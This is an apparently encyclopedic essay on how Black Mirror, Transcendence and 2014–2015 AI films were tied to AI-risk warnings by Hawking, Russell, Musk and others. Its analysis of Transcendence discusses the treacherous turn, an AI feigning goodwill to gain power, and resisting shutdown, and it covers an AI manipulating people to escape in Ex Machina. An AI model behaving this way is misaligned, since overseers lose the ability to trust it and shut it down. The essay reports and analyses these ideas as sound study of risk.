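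At that rate, a day outside lasts 1.44 million years for the copy, and a second lasts nearly 17 years. The roughly 300,000 years that modern humans have existed would pass in five hours outside. The song, which lasts just under five minutes, would play more than 100 million times for every minute that passes for the officer.

An egg-sized device is unlikely ever to do in a second what a brain does in 17 years, but the problem remains at much lower speeds. At 1,000 times normal speed, a copy accidentally left on from Friday evening to Sunday evening would spend more than five years alone.

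The police are also confused about what the egg contains. A program with Joe's memories is enough to get a useful confession, but punishing it makes sense only if it can suffer and is the man who did the killing. The copy isn't that man, because it didn't exist at the time. The officer is therefore either punishing nobody or, if the copy can feel, torturing someone for another man's crime.

### Whether leaving the copy on is one of the worst wrongs

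The case against the officer can be set out in steps:

1. A program that works just as a brain does feels whatever that brain would feel. **(This is the disputed step.)**
2. The cookie works just as Joe's brain does.
3. So the copy suffers as Joe would if he were alone in the cabin.
4. Suffering is equally bad in a brain and in a chip.
5. Equally intense suffering is worse the longer it lasts.
6. The copy's suffering lasts 1.44 million years for each day outside.
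7. So leaving it on for a day is among the worst things anyone could do to an individual.

The best-known reason to reject the first step comes from the philosopher John Searle, who pointed out that a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't leave anybody wet. On this view, a simulation of Joe's misery needn't contain any misery. The usual reply is that some simulations are the real thing, since a computer that simulates adding two numbers does add them. Philosophers still disagree about whether feeling is more like rain or more like arithmetic.

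The sixth step is also weak because a brain couldn't store a million years of memories, so an exact copy would forget nearly all of them and might stop thinking in any recognizable way. Pain still hurts even if it is later forgotten, but if the copy sank into something like sleep, most of those years would matter little.

Doubt about whether the copy feels anything doesn't excuse the officer. If there is a 1% chance that it does, the expected suffering is still 14,400 years a day. At one in a million, it is about 17 months a day. People are rightly suspicious of arithmetic like this, because a big enough number can outweigh any amount of doubt. But the officer gains nothing worth having by leaving the cookie on, so even a small chance of torture is reason enough to pause it. Pausing is safer than deleting, which might kill someone. The decision would be much harder if the copies were doing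 something valuable, such as testing treatments for a disease.

The episode has become an example in the risk debate. Daniel (2017) opened *S-risks*, a talk to effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good), with Greta's copy. An *s-risk* is a risk of severe suffering on a cosmic scale, far more than all the suffering on Earth so far. Daniel wanted his audience to imagine the story multiplied, because one unhappy assistant isn't an s-risk. He thought it virtually certain that the story would never happen as shown. Running many copies can produce as much experience as speeding one up, since about 526 million copies at normal speed would together live through 1,000 years every minute.

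Daniel reports that philosophers disagree about artificial sentience but that most current views allow it in principle. He then describes how sentient programs could be harmed by accident. The first ones might be unable to communicate, so people could make them suffer without noticing. A superintelligence with a goal as mundane as making paperclips might run sentient simulations to learn about paperclip production. Bostrom calls this kind of harm "mindcrime".

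In "White Christmas", Matt illustrates Daniel's claim that terrible suffering doesn't require cruelty, because he only wants Greta's copy to obey. Daniel left out the officer in the same episode, who speeds up Joe's time even though he already has Joe's confession. Daniel may still be right that accidents and conflicts are likelier causes than sadism, but the episode gives one example of suffering with sadism and one without. He also warned against assuming that the worst risk is the best one to work on, since that depends on how likely it is and whether anyone can prevent it.

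### Prisoners in a game and residents of a town

The villain of "USS Callister" is a man who is deliberately cruel to programs. Robert Daly, a programmer whose colleagues look down on him, steals traces of their DNA and puts digital copies of them in a private version of his company's space game. When the copy of a new employee, Nanette, won't obey, he removes her face so that she can't breathe. He has also killed a copy of another colleague's small son in front of that colleague's copy.

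DNA couldn't produce these copies, because it doesn't hold memories. Identical twins, for example, have nearly the same DNA but different memories. Brooker's first draft explained the copies' memories with an implant that recorded everything people saw and heard, but he cut it as too much detail. In the finished episode, a character calls the device "a gizmo" and it isn't explained further.

The copies' escape shows that they are not the people they came from. They find intimate pictures in the real Nanette's online account and use them to blackmail her into stealing the DNA from Daly's flat. Nanette's copy is blackmailing the original, so the two already have different interests. The copies need the DNA because Daly could otherwise delete them and make new ones to torment. Strictly, the new copies would be different people from the present ones, just as the present ones are different people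 from the originals, but the crew fear for them as they would for themselves.

Brooker wrote "San Junipero" partly to prove that he could imagine a hopeful use of technology. Yorkie, paralyzed for forty years, and Kelly, who is dying, meet as young women in a simulated seaside town. Old people can visit the town for a few hours a week, and the dead can live there permanently. Both women choose euthanasia and move there permanently.

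Whether Kelly survives is the hardest identity question in the series, because no original is left to dispute the copy's claim to be her. If the operators had copied her a week early, a young Kelly would have been dancing in the town while the old one lay in bed, still about to die and little comforted by the copy's existence. Waiting until she is dead avoids having two Kellys at once, but it doesn't obviously change what the copying does.

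Kelly can reasonably answer that she has visited for weeks and gone home with her memories of the place, so there is no sudden break between the woman in bed and the one in the town. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that such continuity of memory and character is what matters in survival, even if it falls short of strict identity, and if he was right, Kelly loses little by being a copy.

Brooker and his producer Annabel Jones developed the town from the idea of virtual consciousness in "White Christmas", so Kelly's heaven relies on much the same invention as Joe's torment. Kelly and Yorkie agree to live there, and Yorkie tells Kelly that residents can leave for good whenever they like. But residents still depend on whoever owns the servers, which the last shot shows in long, blinking rows.

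### Robot bees and robot dogs

In "Hated in the Nation", a government replaces extinct bees with robots and secretly uses them for surveillance, which is why they can recognize faces. Garrett Scholes, a former employee of the manufacturer, takes control of them and invites the public to name a victim each day with the hashtag #DeathTo. The bees kill whoever gets the most mentions. When an official uses what looks like the off switch, it sends the bees after everyone who posted the hashtag, and 387,036 people die.

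The bees have no aims of their own, so this is a story about misuse on a large scale. A murderer with a gun would need an army to kill that many people, and soldiers, unlike the bees, can refuse. Brooker was thinking about online mobs. He had received violent messages over a 2004 newspaper column about George W. Bush, and he also drew on Jon Ronson's book about public shaming.

Scale is also a central argument of people who want to ban autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. In November 2017, Stuart Russell and the Future of Life Institute released *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which tiny drones find people by their faces and kill them. The drones resemble Brooker's bees from a year earlier, but no link is documented. In Interview Magazine's *Black Mirror Creator Charlie Brooker on Drones, Rabbit Holes, and Broligarchy*, Brooker expects future drones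 to be the size of a matchbox and able to stab someone in the eye over lunch.

In the simpler "Metalhead," Bella and two companions break into a warehouse for a box of teddy bears. A four-legged robot guard kills the other two and hunts her across the countryside. She climbs a tree and throws sweets at the robot to keep waking it until its battery dies, but it recharges at sunrise. She destroys it with a shotgun, but by then it has sprayed trackers into her face and neck, and more robots are coming.

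The dog hunts Bella without hating her or considering whether a box of toys is worth three lives. The makers imagined that someone had deployed the dogs in a war. If so, the dogs are following an order with no end date, though the episode never reveals what the order was.

Looper's *Black Mirror Creator Talks The Real-World Inspiration For 'Metalhead'* quotes Brooker on his source, Boston Dynamics videos in which robots get knocked over, look pathetic and slowly stand up again. The episode's director, David Slade, told The Ringer (2017) that everyone involved was "terrified" of those robots.

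In Brooker's first draft, a human operator controls the robot dog from his home across an ocean, and he leaves to bathe his children while it watches Bella in her tree. Brooker cut the operator because the scene felt "superfluous", according to Looper, and the dog became an autonomous weapon.

Science & Film's *The Dog in Black Mirror's "Metalhead"* discusses the episode alongside the work of Peter Asaro, a robotics researcher. In a 2016 paper, Asaro asked his profession to stop designing systems that use force autonomously, to ensure that people keep "meaningful control" over lethal robots, and to consider a permanent ban. The father at bath time would have been a good test of the word "meaningful", because he is formally in charge but this doesn't make Bella any safer.

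The real robots carried no weapons, though DARPA paid for some early designs. In 2022 Boston Dynamics and five other companies pledged not to arm their general-purpose robots, but armed forces have still used robot dogs.

### What Brooker has said about AI since 2023

Katwala (2023), in *Black Mirror's Charlie Brooker Wants to Break the Content Machine*, asked Brooker whether he worried about AI as an existential threat. Brooker said yes, "in as much as I'm worried about everything else". In another interview that year, he joked that AI might be fine on Wednesday and turn everyone into goo on Thursday. The joke is a fair summary of Good's intelligence explosion, which suggests that Brooker knew the argument by then.

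Brooker had also asked ChatGPT for a *Black Mirror* story. JoBlo's *Black Mirror creator Charlie Brooker on why AI "worries" him* quotes him as feeling "animal terror" for a couple of sentences and then boredom, because the outline was so derivative. Some news reports misrepresented this as ChatGPT having written an episode. Brooker told Dazed that this never happened, and that the sixth season had finished shooting before ChatGPT came out. He was judging an early chatbot, so his verdict is weak evidence about later ones.

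Most of his worries since then concern work and power. He told The Latch that people in charge were already planning to use AI to replace others. At the 2025 Edinburgh TV Festival, he passed on another writer's prediction that executives would feed scripts into a program, watch a rough video and send notes on that (DeArmitt, *Black Mirror's Charlie Brooker isn't worried about AI taking writers' jobs*).

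Brooker said in Michigan Public's *'Black Mirror' creator pulls from reality in dystopian season 7, out now* (2025) that he doesn't consult scientists because he fears hearing that he got it all wrong. He follows technology news but isn't trying to influence policy, and he describes the show as his way of worrying entertainingly. An adviser from the risk debate therefore probably didn't shape the episodes, though Brooker could have come across the debate's ideas in his reading.

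He also told Michigan Public that technology is a neutral tool and that the trouble in almost all his episodes comes from a person who misuses it or doesn't think ahead. Matt, Daly and Scholes fit this description. His account leaves out the possibility that concerns alignment researchers most, a system that pursues an aim nobody meant to give it.

### The 2025 season

Two episodes of the seventh season, released in April 2025, are about copied minds that cost money to keep running. In "Common People", a teacher has a medical emergency, and her husband pays a company to run part of her brain from its servers. The price rises, and on the cheaper plan she recites advertisements without noticing. Brooker told Michigan Public that his own Alexa device had begun showing adverts that he couldn't switch off. The episode raises a different identity question because there is no second woman to compare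 her with. She is still herself in most respects, but a company decides some of what she says. In a sequel to "USS Callister", the escaped copies rob other players because staying alive in the online game costs money.

"Plaything" departs furthest from the idea of technology as a neutral tool. A games journalist in the 1990s steals a program full of small digital creatures that aren't copies of anyone. They chirp in a language he can't understand at first. An acquaintance tortures and kills them for fun, and the journalist murders him. Decades later, the journalist lets the police arrest him so that the creatures can get into a government computer, from which they send a signal that makes people everywhere collapse. The episode doesn't reveal whether the signal harms or improves them.

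The creatures closely resemble Daniel's first generation of sentient programs, which suffer because they can't tell anyone. Like Samaritan in *Person of Interest*, the creatures also have a hidden plan and a human helper. In January 2026, Brooker told Glassman that the series would be back "just in time for reality to catch up with it" (Glassman, 2026, *Charlie Brooker Reveals Black Mirror Will Return*).

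## Transcendence and the scientists' article of 2014

*Transcendence* (2014) tells another story about a digital copy of a dying person, but this copy can expand across the internet. Wally Pfister, who had been Christopher Nolan's cinematographer, directed it from a script by Jack Paglen. It did badly at the box office. The film is part of the AI risk debate because Stephen Hawking and three other scientists used its April 2014 release as the occasion for an article about superintelligence.

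### An upload that heals people and gathers power

A member of an anti-technology group called RIFT shoots Will Caster, an AI researcher, with a radioactive bullet. Before Will dies, his wife Evelyn, also a computer scientist, and their friend Max copy his mind into a computer. RIFT comes to destroy the machine, so Evelyn connects the copy to the internet.

The upload makes a fortune and has Evelyn build a huge data center in a desert town. There the upload cures diseases, makes people enormously strong, cleans waterways and regrows forests. It can also speak through the people it has treated. Max, the FBI and RIFT join forces against it, and Evelyn persuades it to accept a computer virus. She and the upload die, and the internet and electric power fail everywhere. According to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Transcendence*, it appears only afterward that the upload wanted to repair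 the environment.

People fear the upload because they couldn't stop it if it went wrong. Malice, a misspecified goal and an awakened mind all explain the danger poorly, since the upload hates nobody, shares Evelyn's hopes for the planet and isn't trying to escape. Morgan Freeman, who plays Will's old teacher, says in the production notes on SAMDB, a film database, that a good person with too much power could do more harm than good, an argument that also applies to human rulers.

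### What the advisers changed

Before shooting began, Pfister flew in two scientists from the University of California, Berkeley, the neuroscientist Jose Carmena and the nanotechnology researcher Michel Maharbiz. They had already edited the script line by line, and spent ten hours going through it again with him. Steven Zeitchik of the Los Angeles Times reports that they discussed the density of brain signals, the limits of nanotechnology and how to define consciousness.

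Carmena describes the two advisers' main contributions in *Transcendence*, a Sloan Science and Film interview with them both. Copying Will's brain would require opening his skull, so they devised a procedure that looked invasive but suited a PG-13 film. They also advised on the nanotechnology and rewrote some of the scientists' dialogue.

The film still contains plenty of bad science. Maharbiz said that the nanotechnology breaks "tons of laws of thermodynamics", because rebuilding solar panels as fast as the film shows would take far too much energy. He was also amused that the upload sends itself to a satellite in 32 seconds. Even at one byte for each of a brain's roughly 100 trillion connections, it would have to send about 3 terabytes a second. Over a fast one-gigabit link, the transfer would take more than nine days.

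The advisers were more cautious about uploading itself. Carmena said he didn't know whether anyone could upload even a monkey's mind. His laboratory translates brain signals into intentions, such as moving an arm or a cursor, and he saw a huge leap from there to copying someone's experience.

Pfister's consultations with Carmena and Maharbiz are a documented link to neuroscience and nanotechnology, but not to AI risk research. Carmena told Sloan Science and Film that he didn't worry about conscious machines because too little is known about them. Maharbiz didn't find the film alarmist and called it "fairly benign", since the machine doesn't turn out to be Skynet, the murderous network in *The Terminator*. Pfister also consulted the neuroscientist Christof Koch, who later discussed the film on the radio.

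Pfister's idea of the singularity differs from the one in the risk debate. In the production notes, he defines it as uploading a human brain into a supercomputer, which then becomes sentient. Good's intelligence explosion requires a machine that improves its own design, but it doesn't require a copied brain or sentience.

Zeitchik gives the budget as $100 million, and other estimates run to $150 million. The film sold about $103 million in tickets worldwide, and cinemas keep a large share of that. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction suggests that audiences disliked not knowing whether the upload was good because they were used to clear heroes and villains. It also says the film can be seen as an update of old stories about disembodied brains. Electronic Design's *Stephen Hawking and coauthors warn of AI danger* reports that the critic Scott Foundas linked the film to the "culture of technophobia"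 behind the hostile computer in *2001*.

### Baum's argument about the launch and the shutdown

Seth Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, was interested in the ambiguity that may have hurt ticket sales. Baum (2014), in *Film Review*, starts with the AI's launch, which Will's wound rushes, leaving no time for testing or reflection. A real project might face similar pressure from a rival or from a disaster that AI could help with.

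RIFT makes the haste worse. Baum points out that RIFT's shooting of Will leads to the upload, and that its break-in then drives the uploaded Will onto the internet. RIFT later releases a video of an enhanced man lifting an 800-pound object, hoping to horrify people, but some of them volunteer for the same treatment.

Baum also warns that a launch may be irreversible. The characters get a second chance only because the upload agrees to take the virus. Many commentators expect real AI to be more powerful than this upload. People might never be able to shut it down, so they would have to get every launch right the first time.

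Baum then asks whether the characters should have destroyed the upload. He gives seven considerations, which amount to the following:

1. Humanity probably needs electronics to build a good AI, settle space or achieve anything else of comparable value.
2. Without electronics, civilization can last about a billion years at most, because it can't leave Earth.
3. With electronics, it could settle space and last many orders of magnitude longer.
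4. The upload was an AI and was moving toward these goals.
5. It seemed conscious and happy, though nobody can be sure.
6. It made changes that most people would consider good.
7. Given this record, it would more likely than not have continued to improve the world. **(This step needs the most support.)**

Baum concludes that destroying the upload was wrong if electronics are gone forever, because humanity loses an astronomically large future. He thinks destroying the upload was right if the loss is temporary, because people gain time to think about AI and will probably make a better decision next time. The film shows the internet still missing years later but leaves open whether it will ever return.

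### Whether a good record is enough

How much the seventh step matters depends on how bad a bad upload could be. Suppose a billion years without electronics is worth 1 and a good future in space is worth 1,000, which is low compared with Baum's estimate.

| Worst outcome if the upload turns bad | Value | Keep the upload if its chance of staying good is above |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 0 | 0.1% |
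| Misery on the same scale as the good future | −1,000 | About 50% |

If extinction is the worst possible outcome, Baum's argument requires only a tiny chance that the upload will stay good. But an upload that can speak through its patients might do something worse than kill people. In that case, shown in the second row, his argument depends entirely on the upload being "more likely than not" to stay good.

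The upload's good deeds are weak evidence that it means well. An upload that wanted power would also cure the sick, because grateful patients become workers and guards. Mother's kindness to Daughter in *I Am Mother* is similarly weak evidence. A power-seeking upload would turn against people, in what Bostrom calls the treacherous turn, only once it no longer needed them.

The best evidence of the upload's goodwill is that it accepts the virus. Instrumental convergence implies that an AI with almost any other goal would have refused it. Suppose the upload is at first equally likely to be good or bad, and that a good one would accept the virus 30% of the time and a bad one 1% of the time. Acceptance then raises the probability that it is good to about 97%. But the characters can get this evidence only by destroying the upload.

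The closing scene weakens even this evidence by hinting that some of the upload's tiny machines survive in a shielded garden, so the upload may have given up less than Evelyn thought. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction argues that the upload could surely have found a way to survive and must have chosen its own end. On that reading, it may have concluded that people would do better without it, and people never really controlled the shutdown.

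Baum's conclusion about a temporary loss also needs more support. Let p be the chance that the upload stays good, r the chance that civilization recovers from the blackout, and q the chance that it then builds a good AI. If failure counts as 0 and delay costs nothing, destroying the upload is better only when

r × q > p

If r is 80% and q is 70%, their product is 56%, so an upload with a 60% chance of staying good would be the better choice. Baum expects people to be more careful after living through one AI, which would raise q. But the blackout might kill many of the people who know how to build a safe AI.

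Baum's seven considerations don't include the immediate deaths that would follow as hospitals and water systems failed and cities soon ran short of food. These deaths hardly affect the calculation when they are weighed against a future a thousand times as valuable, and some people would take that as a reason to distrust the calculation.

### How the article came about

The four scientists got the idea for their article from a meeting, not from the film. Max Tegmark writes in *Life 3.0* (2017) that about thirty people came to his house near Boston on March 15, 2014, for the first meeting of the Future of Life Institute. They agreed that their first major goal should be to make AI safety research mainstream. Frank Wilczek, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist and Tegmark's colleague at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, suggested an opinion article.

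Tegmark recruited Hawking and Stuart Russell, whom he had not yet met. The New York Times and many other American newspapers rejected the article, so Tegmark posted it on his Huffington Post blog. The site's founder, Arianna Huffington, wrote that she was "thrilled to have it" and put it at the top of the front page.

Tegmark's account of the article doesn't mention *Transcendence*, which opened in the United States five weeks after the meeting. The article used the film mostly for a topical opening sentence, and it is unclear whether the rejected drafts had a similar one. In the short story that opens Tegmark's book, though, a team building a superintelligence recalls that the AI in *Transcendence* made its first millions on the stock market.

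Russell had been thinking about the subject for years. Notes of a February 2014 conversation with him, published by Open Philanthropy (2014), mention a workshop called "The Big Picture" that he ran in the late 1990s. According to the notes, earlier workshops on human-level AI had dealt more with whether it was feasible than with how much its effects might vary. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell says that the article's line about the biggest event in human history came from a talk he had given before the film opened, and that the article publicly committed him to the view that his own field might endanger humanity.

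### What the four scientists argued

In *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines* (2014), Hawking and his co-authors warn that people may dismiss intelligent machines as science fiction because of films such as *Transcendence*. They point to self-driving cars, a computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and assistants such as Siri as early results of an "IT arms race". They write that success in creating AI could help end war, disease and poverty, and would be the biggest event in human history, but might also be the last.

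The scientists separate the risks by time. Soon, armies may use weapons that choose their own targets. Later, AI may make some people rich while disrupting the lives of others. Further ahead, machines may improve themselves as Good described, and then manipulate leaders or invent weapons nobody understands. They argue that no physical law prevents matter from computing better than a brain does. This argument supports the claim that superintelligence is possible but not any prediction of when it will arrive.

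The four scientists write that AI's short-term effects depend on who controls it, and its long-term effects on "whether it can be controlled at all". A military drone raises the question of who is in control, because it obeys its commander, who may be a tyrant. Will's upload raises the question of whether control is possible. But if people could control a superintelligence, it would again matter who did, because that person would have more power than any tyrant so far.

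The best-known passage compares AI to an alien civilization. If aliens announced that they would arrive in a few decades, people would not just reply that they would leave the lights on, yet the scientists think this is roughly how people are treating AI. The comparison is a good answer to the idea that anything decades away can wait, but it assumes that AI really is on its way. Tegmark reports that in December 2014 the roboticist Rodney Brooks told him he was 100% sure superhuman AI wouldn't arrive in Tegmark's lifetime, and refused to lower this to 99%.

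The comparison to aliens also understates what people can do about AI. People choose how to build an AI and whether to launch it, but they can't redesign an alien. Preparing for AI should therefore be more useful than preparing for aliens.

The article never explains why a superintelligence would harm anyone. It doesn't mention misspecified goals or instrumental convergence, so a reader who had just seen the film might assume the danger came from copying an ambitious man. It warns only that an intelligence explosion might go differently than in the film, without saying how.

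They also say that little serious research on these problems takes place outside nonprofit institutes, and name four: Bostrom's institute at Oxford, MIRI, the Future of Life Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The claim was fair, given how small the field was in 2014. But Tegmark had just co-founded the Future of Life Institute, and its founders didn't celebrate its incorporation until May 23. According to Cambridge's Faculty of Philosophy (2014), Hawking, Tegmark and Russell all sat on the Cambridge center's advisory board. The biographical notes under the article mention neither connection.

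### Two versions and a new headline

The Independent, a British newspaper, published the article on May 1 with small changes to the text and a very different headline.

| | Huffington Post, April | The Independent, May 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Headline | Calls for an end to complacency about superintelligent machines | Names Hawking and *Transcendence*, and asks whether people take AI seriously enough |
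| The film | "debuts this weekend" | "playing in cinemas" |
| Dismissing intelligent machines | "our worst mistake ever" | "our worst mistake in history" |
| The aliens send | A text message | A message |
| Who does the research | "small non-profit institutes" | "non-profit institutes" |
| Who should think about it | Everyone, "not only scientists, industrialists and generals" | Everyone |

The argument is the same in both versions of the article. The Independent's headline, *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, matters more than the edits because it presents the article as Hawking's response to a film. Hawking was the most famous of the four scientists who wrote it, but Russell was the only AI researcher, and Tegmark had organized the article.

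Other outlets followed the headline. TechRadar's *Stephen Hawking warns of a future where Siri is in control* stated as fact that the film had got Hawking thinking, although the plan for the article came from Wilczek. The Christian Post's *Stephen Hawking Warns Artificial Intelligence Could be 'Worst Mistake in History'* opened with a speech by Johnny Depp's character. Its title also made the warning sound stronger, since the scientists had said that dismissing intelligent machines, not building them, might be the worst mistake. A blogger who quoted the closing paragraphs titled the post *We should take Skynet seriously*.

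### How readers and broadcasters responded

People who had discussed AI risk online for years were mostly pleased with the article. One forum commenter called it the biggest endorsement the cause had received. Another gave little weight to the physicists, who were writing outside their field, but was startled to see Russell's name. Some complained that the article contained hardly any argument and wouldn't have persuaded them. A defender replied that six paragraphs for a general audience had room for little more than the writers' authority. Others disliked seeing the subject on a site full of celebrity gossip.

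The wider public may hardly have noticed the article. In May 2014, James Hamblin wrote in The Atlantic that Hawking had published an article mentioning Johnny Depp and warning that computers threatened humanity, and that few people really cared.

Tegmark remembers the response differently. He says the Huffington Post's front page started a wave of coverage that lasted all year, with Elon Musk and Bill Gates joining in. Hamblin was writing within weeks of publication, so both could be right. But Tegmark's account doesn't prove that the article caused the later coverage. When Musk warned in August that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons, he recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which might have attracted attention even without *Transcendence*.

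The film's clearest benefit was airtime. On May 9, *The Perils of Artificial Intelligence* (Olney, 2014), a 51-minute public radio program, opened with *Transcendence* and Hawking's warning. The same day, *Science Goes To The Movies* (Science Friday, 2014) gave Russell and Koch nearly 27 minutes to review the film. The film gave producers an obvious reason to invite them that week, and the guests could go well beyond its plot.

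Russell used the time to give the explanation missing from the article. MIRI's *Christof Koch and Stuart Russell on machine superintelligence* reproduces excerpts in which he compares a superintelligence to the genie in the lamp, a comparison he repeated in *Of myths and moonshine* that November. He said that a machine told to end human suffering might do so by ending human life, and that lawmakers have failed for 300 years to write tax laws without loopholes. Both examples illustrate the problem of a misspecified goal, which *Transcendence* barely addresses.

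Koch stressed a different weakness, that ordinary programmers would have to write the safeguards and that software is full of bugs. He also described a poll at a recent meeting of physicists, who ranked runaway AI or self-copying nanomachines just behind nuclear war among existential threats to humanity. The poll covered only one meeting, and physicists have no special knowledge of AI.

Russell told listeners that most AI researchers are like the Casters, absorbed in the next puzzle. But he had held a meeting in Paris that Tuesday and was finding that senior people who had never voiced concern in public were privately taking the risk seriously. Tegmark says that many of the worried researchers he knew had kept quiet for fear of seeming alarmist. These researchers already understood the problem better than any film could explain it, so Russell's signature may have encouraged them more than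 Hawking's fame or Depp's.

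## Warnings in film coverage and documentaries

After the scientists' article of April 2014, journalists regularly paired new AI films with warnings from famous people. A film release makes a good *news peg*, a current event that gives the press a reason to run a story. AI safety seldom provided one, because a danger that may be decades away changes little from day to day. A film has a release date, free publicity pictures and a director who wants to give interviews. A reporter could add a quotation from Elon Musk or Stephen Hawking and ask a professor how realistic the robot was.

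Live Science's *'Chappie': How Realistic Is the Film's Artificial Intelligence?* quoted Wolfgang Fink, a Caltech physicist and AI expert, as saying that "major aspects" of systems like Chappie had existed for some time. Fink may have been the roboticist the film's publicists had offered to reporters. The Christian Science Monitor's *How soon can we build a 'Chappie'?* reused his remark but also interviewed Robert Lindsay, a retired computer scientist who thought humanlike AI was a long way off.

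International Business Times UK used a warning from Hawking to introduce a list of seven films about dangerous AI. The writer joked that people ignore their best minds but will drop everything for a good movie.

### The warnings of 2014 and 2015

None of the best-known warnings in these articles needed a film as its occasion.

| Date | Who | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| August 2014 | Musk, on Twitter | AI is "potentially more dangerous than nukes" |
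| October 24, 2014 | Musk, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) | AI is probably the "biggest existential threat", and developing it is "summoning the demon" |
| December 2, 2014 | Hawking, to the BBC | Full AI "could spell the end of the human race" |
| January 2015 | Researchers' open letter | AI systems must do what people want them to do |
| January 2015 | Bill Gates, on Reddit | He doesn't understand why some people aren't concerned |

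Musk and Hawking both gave their most quoted warnings in answer to questions. According to Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014), an audience member at an aerospace event asked Musk about AI. The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* reports that Hawking gave his warning when an interviewer asked about his new speech system, which used a basic form of AI. Short answers like these are easy to quote but leave out most of the argument.

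Musk compared AI to the demon in stories where a man with a pentagram and holy water is sure he can control what he summons (Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk*). The comparison is about losing control, but demons are also malicious, so it encourages the misunderstanding researchers complain about, that AI would be dangerous because it is evil. Musk also said that the film computer HAL 9000 would be "like a puppy dog" next to what was possible. The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over?* compared Musk to Tony Stark, who builds Ultron in the film released six months later.

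Hawking said that AI could redesign itself at an ever-increasing rate, while slow biological evolution would hold people back. This argument, Good's intelligence explosion, explains how a machine might overtake people but not why it would harm them.

The Future of Life Institute's open letter was much calmer. It called for research to make AI reliable and beneficial, which is close to a definition of alignment. Nick Bostrom, who signed it, complained that people thought about the risks in terms of Hollywood plots such as *Terminator* (Oxford Martin School).

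By December 2014, Bostrom's book and the remarks by Musk and Hawking had drawn excited media coverage. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) began with that coverage, then turned to a survey of the most-cited living AI scientists. The scientists strongly expected machines to be able to do most human jobs at some point this century, but thought it very hard to predict when.

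### How articles combined films and warnings

Halfway through 2015, ScreenCrush (2015) called dangerous AI the year's most important trend in film. Fortune covered *Chappie* in *Many scientists dismiss the fear of robots* (Sherman, 2015), and Popular Science did so in *Why A Real CHAPPiE Robot Would Be More Of A Mystery*. The physicist Gleiser (2015) wrote about *Ex Machina* for a science blog, and an academic reviewed it for The Conversation. Discover covered *Age of Ultron* in *'Avengers: Age of Ultron' and the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*. The table compares what each article took from the experts with what happens in the film.

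| Article | Experts' claim | Film | Did the writer keep them apart? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sherman | A self-improving AI could escape control | A childlike robot learns from criminals | Mostly, but the director appears as one of the optimists |
| The Christian Science Monitor | AI may be more dangerous than nuclear weapons | The same | No, the danger becomes self-awareness |
| Popular Science | AI could threaten humanity | The same | No, the film becomes a reply to Hawking and Musk |
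| Scientific American | Superintelligent machines could threaten humanity | The same | Yes |
| Gleiser | People's fate could depend on AI, as gorillas' fate depends on people | A robot charms a man into freeing her | No |
| The Conversation | Uncontrolled AI could be dangerous | The same | Yes |
| Discover | AI is probably the biggest existential threat | A peacekeeping AI tries to wipe out humanity | Only partly |

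The Monitor's article shows how context can change a warning's meaning. It says that the step to self-awareness is what makes people uneasy, recalls that Skynet attacked after becoming self-aware, and then quotes Musk's tweet about nuclear weapons. The tweet did not mention self-awareness, but a reader could easily conclude that Musk feared self-aware AI and that AI without self-awareness would be safe.

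Popular Science makes a different mistake when it says that *Chappie* "ultimately rejects the warnings" of Hawking and Musk. Blomkamp's fictional robot turns out well, but that is no more evidence about real AI than if it had turned out badly. For most of the film, Chappie is also far from the AI that Hawking had in mind, since the robot believes that knives put people to sleep.

Gleiser ends by advising readers to take *Ex Machina* and Bostrom seriously, as though they made the same case. They agree on one point, that a machine might manipulate people to escape. But in Bostrom's comparison, gorillas are at the mercy of people because people are much more intelligent, whereas Ava wins mainly because Caleb is attracted to her and Nathan is careless. Gleiser sees this difference and treats sex appeal as an extra danger that philosophers had left out. That is a reasonable addition, although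 it makes the threat seem to come more from seduction than from superior intelligence.

The review in The Conversation argues that *Ex Machina* is about a male fantasy of a subservient sex robot and the fear that she might fight back. It accuses the press of seizing on a *Terminator*-like uprising while ignoring more cautious material. As an example, it cites the research paper published with the open letter, which reported "overall scepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion". But the paper was quoting a panel of AI researchers from several years earlier, and that panel still wanted more research on preventing unexpected behavior, so quoting only the skepticism makes the paper sound more dismissive than it was.

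Discover's article correctly describes Ultron as wanting peace and deciding to get it by eliminating everyone. The article could have used this to explain misspecified goals, but it attributes the danger to AI's independence from human control. Like the Christian Post, it misreports what the 2014 scientists' article called the worst mistake in history. As a remedy, it cites the computer scientist Susan Epstein's proposal to build less capable machines that leave people the tasks that people do better.

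James Barrat's *Bow Down Humans! Could an Evil AI Like Ultron Become Our Master?* repeats, almost word for word, the 2014 article's line about who controls AI and whether anyone can, without mentioning the article. Barrat's objection to *Her* was better than his objection to *Age of Ultron*. He thought the ending of *Her* was unrealistic because a real superintelligence would pursue goals and gather resources instead of drifting away.

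Headlines simplified film-makers' views. In Engadget's *'Ex Machina' director embraces the rise of superintelligent AI* (2015), Alex Garland describes running into the limits of his own understanding. He found it troubling that most people have to take this research on faith, since nobody can judge the ethics of something they don't understand. He did tell Hypable that AI would be an improvement, but he meant strong AI, a machine with a humanlike mind, not existing software. Motherboard also asked him about Musk and Hawking. Garland had taken his idea from a book on consciousness, but the timing of the film's release made him a commentator on existential risk.

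Some coverage left out the warnings almost entirely. TheWrap's *'Avengers: Age of Ultron,' 'Ex Machina' Reflect Hollywood's Growing Obsession With Artificial Intelligence* attributed the films to the spread of voice assistants and connected homes. Its AI expert, Carlos Guestrin, said he was very optimistic and compared worries about AI to early worries about the internet, which privacy policies had helped settle.

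### The critics and their replies

Sherman quotes five people who thought the fears were overblown, but they reject different things:

- David Autor, an economist, doubts that machines will soon replace people in work that needs common sense, because people know more than they can put into words.
- Jeff Hawkins, who founded a machine intelligence company, says there will be no intelligence explosion and that people can easily change direction if a threat appears.
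- Eric Horvitz of Microsoft expects people to be "very proactive" and so to keep control.
- Deborah Johnson, an ethicist, points out that people decide what to delegate to a drone and are responsible for it.
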